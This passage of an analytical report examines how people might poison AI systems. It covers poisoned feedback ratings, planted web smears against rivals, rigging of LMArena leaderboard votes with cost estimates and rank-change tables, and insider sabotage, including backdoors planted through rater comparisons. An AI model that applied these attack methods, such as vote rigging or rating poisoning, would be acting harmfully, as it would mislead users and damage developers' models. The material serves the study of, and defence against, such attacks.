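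Some volunteer efforts last for years, usually because people get something from each contribution. Krytyka Polityczna found r/poisonai still posting versions of the president's death almost daily in July, and its members can enjoy the posts even if no chatbot repeats them. Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's moderators are also unpaid, and they now spend some of their time removing material that marketers plant for chatbots to find. Harvard's *Tay*, an essay on Microsoft's experiment, contrasts Tay's users with the volunteers who contribute to the weather service Weathernews. The essay suggests that a common purpose made destructive behavior less likely at Weathernews, whereas Microsoft offered Tay as entertainment and let users decide what was entertaining.

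Self-interest can also keep a protest going. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that a programmer named Aaron built Nepenthes, software that traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages, after noticing that Facebook's crawler had visited his site more than 30 million times. Nepenthes can also feed crawlers gibberish meant to poison models. Its users have a reason to leave it running even if it never harms a model, because it ties up crawlers that were burdening their websites. The forum add-on also needs little commitment, since it keeps serving links after its owner loses interest.

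Automatic methods work less well for ratings. A script that rated answers for thousands of volunteers would make their accounts behave alike, and they would lose the advantage of being real people with ordinary histories. A small private group might do better than a crowd. If the laboratory figures held for a commercial assistant, 20 people could supply the 200 ratings needed in an evening without warning anyone.

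## Competitors who want a rival to look worse

A company could have 20 of its employees spend an evening trying to manipulate a model to hurt a competitor. A manufacturer might do this to make assistants warn people off a rival's product, which requires changing a model's answers on only one subject. An AI developer might do it to make a rival's model worse in general.

### False reports and planted criticism

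People already try to hurt competitors by reporting their legitimate content as abusive so that a company's systems will penalize it. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization. He reproduces a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. The post shows that people were discussing the method by 2018, but it doesn't show how often it worked.

He advises companies to check that reports are genuine before penalizing anyone, and not to assume that whoever benefits from fake activity caused it. Google had seen countless cases in which attackers promoted innocent people's content, either to cover their tracks or to get Google to punish those people. A rival of Brindlewater could therefore promote Brindlewater's filter clumsily through an assistant's feedback so that the developer blames Brindlewater.

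A company could also use ratings to hurt a rival directly, by giving a thumbs down to every answer that recommends it. This would avoid the difficulty of planting a new claim. However, Hillel and colleagues didn't test whether ratings could make a model drop a true recommendation, and the rival's satisfied customers might be rating the same answers highly.

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns web pages. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Campaigns Harm Chinese Companies* describes criminal groups that used AI tools to mass-produce defamatory articles about Xiaomi, Li Auto and Huawei. Police shut down more than 8,000 accounts. The entry is a machine-written summary that doesn't mention competitors or chatbots, but an assistant that searched the web for a Li Auto car could still find such articles.

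Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* (2026) reports that AI answers were repeating the marketing agency's only bad review in 24 years, which dated from 2018. When the agency checked the citations, it found the same wording on multiple sites. The review was presumably genuine, but a competitor could try to produce the same effect.

Sissons, in *Negative GEO experiment*, tested this with an invented person. His agency, which sells GEO, put false accusations of unethical marketing and legal trouble on ten established websites, then asked 11 AI systems the same questions several times a day. After several weeks, only Perplexity and ChatGPT cited the sites. Perplexity repeated the accusations with phrases such as "is reported as", while ChatGPT pointed out that no reliable outlet supported them. The other nine never mentioned him, even though nothing else on the web competed with the planted pages.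 A real company would probably be harder to smear, because it would have its own website, customers and press coverage.

Marketers disagree about how common this is. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* quotes a research firm's chief executive, who thinks competitors can't push a brand down ChatGPT's rankings but can "definitely trash your reputation". An agency head calls it far harder than people assume, particularly against established brands. Both sell services to worried companies. Digiday notes that it is hard to tell a campaign funded by a rival from honest bad reviews, so an accurate count may be impossible.

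### Who gains from a smear

Companies seem to prefer praising themselves to attacking rivals. Microsoft caught 31 companies trying to write to assistants' memories, and in all the examples in Search Engine Journal, a company recommends itself. According to the same article, Shopify publishes dozens of lists of the best online shop platforms and puts itself first in all of them. Such lists also rank competitors lower, without accusing them of anything they could sue over.

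The break-even condition gives another reason. Suppose assistants recommend Brindlewater in 3% of their answers about lead and an invented competitor, Clearholm, in 30%. If a smear makes an assistant stop recommending Clearholm, it will usually recommend some other brand. If the lost recommendations go to the remaining brands in proportion to their existing shares, Brindlewater gets

s = b / (1 − r)

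of them, where *b* is its own share of answers and *r* is Clearholm's. That is 0.03 / 0.70, or about 4%.

In the earlier GEO example, Brindlewater earned $14,400 by raising its own share by two points for 90 days. Lowering Clearholm's share by two points would earn Brindlewater about $620, barely more than the $520 subscription. The other makers would share roughly $13,800 without spending anything, so each of them would rather let another company smear Clearholm.

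Smearing a rival pays better when two companies dominate a market. If Brindlewater and Clearholm each had 45% of the recommendations, Brindlewater would get 82% of whatever Clearholm lost, or about $11,800. Two contractors bidding for the same job would be in a similar position. But dominant companies also have more to lose if someone finds out.

The attacker would bear the legal risk alone. If Brindlewater falsely claims that its own filter removes lead, each customer loses a fairly small sum and few will sue, but a false claim that Clearholm's filter adds lead to water harms a company that has lawyers and can count its lost sales. Clearholm might struggle to prove who was responsible, but even a 1% chance of a $500,000 judgment is an expected penalty of $5,000, about eight times what the smear would earn.

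The victim might also sue the assistant's developer. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries (Manic, 2026, *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*). If other courts agree, developers will have a reason to remove false accusations quickly, and smears will not last as long. But Manic expects AI search tools to stop naming businesses when information about them is uncertain. A competitor might then get a rival left out of answers just by creating doubt about it.

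American courts have been more lenient towards developers. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* describes the case of Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled against him in 2025, partly because OpenAI warns users that answers may be wrong. An American company in Walters' position would have to find whoever planted the claim.

### Making a rival's model worse

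An AI developer could gain much more from harming a competitor than a maker of water filters could. If a coding assistant earns $1 billion a year and one customer in a thousand leaves permanently, other developers can compete for $1 million a year. A developer that won only a fifth of that would earn $200,000 a year, so the roughly $3,000 that 5,000 poisoned ratings might cost would not deter it.

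Customers leave only if they notice that the model has become worse, but its developer would probably notice at about the same time. OpenAI began reversing the GPT-4o update within about three days, which gave monthly subscribers little time to leave. Cursor measures how many of its model's edits stay in users' code, so it would notice a general decline. Most customers would also miss a flaw too narrow for these checks to catch, so few would leave because of it.

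Making a rival's model worse at everything would also take more work. Poisoned ratings on one subject did little to Hillel and colleagues' models on other subjects, so a competitor would have to outweigh honest feedback on thousands of subjects.

A competitor might gain more from a hidden flaw that later caused a scandal. It could teach a rival's coding assistant to leave out a security check, wait a year and tip off a journalist. But the competitor's own customers and staff might use some of the insecure programs the assistant wrote. If anyone traced the flaw to the competitor, it would face a far worse scandal than the one it had caused. There is no public evidence that a developer has tried this.

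### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Developers seem willing to deceive each other on a large scale when they have a clear reason. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The aim was distillation, or training one model on another's output. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

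MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic published no logs that outsiders could check, and it used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Fortune (2026) also asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers routinely distill their own models.

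If the figures are right, a competitor could easily get enough accounts to poison a model's feedback. One rating from each of 24,000 accounts would be nearly five times the 5,000 ratings that planted a new claim in a small model. Bursztein recommends limiting how much training data each user can contribute, but a network that large could stay within the limit. Poisoning would also be harder to notice than copying, which Anthropic recognized partly because near-identical prompts arrived tens of thousands of times.

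The accounts' ratings would still have to get into the training data. The resellers' networks worked through Anthropic's API, which lets programs use its models, and through other companies' cloud platforms. Most of this traffic probably fell outside the chats that Anthropic trains on, so it would not have affected Claude's weights.

Anthropic also says that it identified the companies by matching internet addresses and details attached to requests, some of which corresponded to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A competitor that used the same resellers to poison ratings could expect Anthropic to trace it too. If caught, it might have gained nothing, whereas a company caught copying keeps the data it has collected.

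A company that copies a rival's model needs that model to be good. If MiniMax had taught Claude to write faulty code, it would have collected faulty code to train its own model. The developers with the most accounts on a rival's service may therefore have less reason than other developers to damage it.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Developers can gain directly from false ratings on public leaderboards, which rank models by people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the rankings affect which models people use, where investors put money and ultimately what developers earn. An attacker doesn't need to change any model's weights and can check the published ranking to see whether the false votes are working.

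The site gives each model a score using the Bradley-Terry formula, which estimates the chance that people will prefer model A to model B:

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' scores, and the site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes. Hiding the models' names is supposed to stop people from voting for a favorite. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple program could recognize a chosen model with over 95% accuracy from the words in its answers.

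They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared, which happened in fewer than 2% of interactions.

| Change in rank | False votes | Interactions with the site |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| First to fifth | 1,315 | 82,000 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
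| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Without defenses, Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440, the price of building the program that recognizes the model. If the site required a login and limited each account, the cost would be

C = (I / k)·g + I·w + D,

where I is the number of interactions, *k* the number each account can make, *g* the price of an account, *w* the cost of a message and D the cost of the program. With 100 interactions per account and the earlier prices of 50 cents an account and five cents a message, pushing the top model into second place would cost about $2,400. That is a trivial sum for an AI developer.

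If the top model on a leaderboard falls, only the developer of the second-placed model moves into first place. This removes one of the main objections to smearing a rival, which is that other competitors share the benefit. Even so, Huang and colleagues think developers would find it far easier to vote for their own models. A developer can recognize its own model's answers by checking them against a record of everything the model writes.

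An attacker also doesn't have to wait for a particular model to appear. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that every vote affects every score. If voters keep preferring a weak model to model B, the formula lowers B's score, and model A may overtake B without any votes in matchups that include A. Under ideal conditions, 20,000 votes of this kind raised a model by about ten places, while using only votes involving that model raised it by about four. In a more realistic simulation, models gained three to five places on average.

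Some methods need no false votes. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd to 18th by copying real votes from comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. They also raised models by adding copies of a third model that tended to lose to the target model but beat its rivals. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

Larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to the number of votes they have. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, moving a model up two or three places took under 2% of about 100,000 votes. A similar change on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, might take up to 100,000. Fleisig and colleagues did not try any of this on a live leaderboard.

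*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of votes, or about 50 out of 1.7 million, could change the top rankings. An outsider cannot delete other people's votes, so this is better evidence of how close the top models are than of how much effort an attack would take.

The defenses helped but did not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues estimate that requiring a new prompt each time would add about $2.20 per action. If all 35,000 interactions needed one, the cheapest attack on the top model would cost about $77,000. They also tested each voter's record for suspicious patterns, which caught careless attackers but missed those whose other votes matched the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed these attackers, but it also misled honest readers.

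Min and colleagues threw out votes that contradicted the models' past results, but their best manipulation methods still gained at least six places. Fleisig and colleagues changed the scoring to give less weight to wins by weak models. The largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. The site already had some protection against automated voting, but a careful attacker might have gone unnoticed. A large developer would probably fear a scandal more than the cost, but a small one whose funding depended on its rank might take the risk.

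Rigged votes could also affect a model's weights. LMArena has published more than 100,000 of its votes, which developers could use for preference tuning. An attacker who only wanted a better rank might then accidentally poison another developer's model.

### People on the inside

A competitor might find it easier to recruit someone who works on a rival's models than to get thousands of ratings past the rival's filters. In the best-known case of internal sabotage, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused a doctoral intern of tampering with code in a model training project in June and July 2024. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance said he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. The company dismissed him that August and later sued him. No reports have linked a competitor to the case.

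Insurance Journal (2024) reports that ByteDance sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, an unusually large claim against an intern. In a statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance said the intern had disrupted a research project but had not affected its commercial projects or large models. Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* adds that the company denied rumors of more than $10 million in damage. A company has reasons to play down such an incident in public and to emphasize it in court, so neither account of the harm is entirely reliable.

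If ByteDance's account is right, one intern interfered with a training project for weeks. An outsider sending poisoned ratings would have had to guess which ones reached training, but an intern with access to the code could presumably see what his changes did.

Contractors who rate answers for a developer have less access, but the developer already trusts their ratings. Rando and Tramèr needed about 2,100 poisoned comparisons to plant a general backdoor in small models. A contractor who made 100 comparisons a day could supply that many in 21 working days. A developer that had two people judge each pair might notice a rater who kept disagreeing with the others.

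A competitor that recruits an insider, instead of buying accounts to rate responses, runs the risk that the employee could confess and name whoever paid. Someone willing to betray an employer would also be more valuable as a source of information than as a saboteur, because a competitor that learned how a rival trained its models could use this to improve its own.
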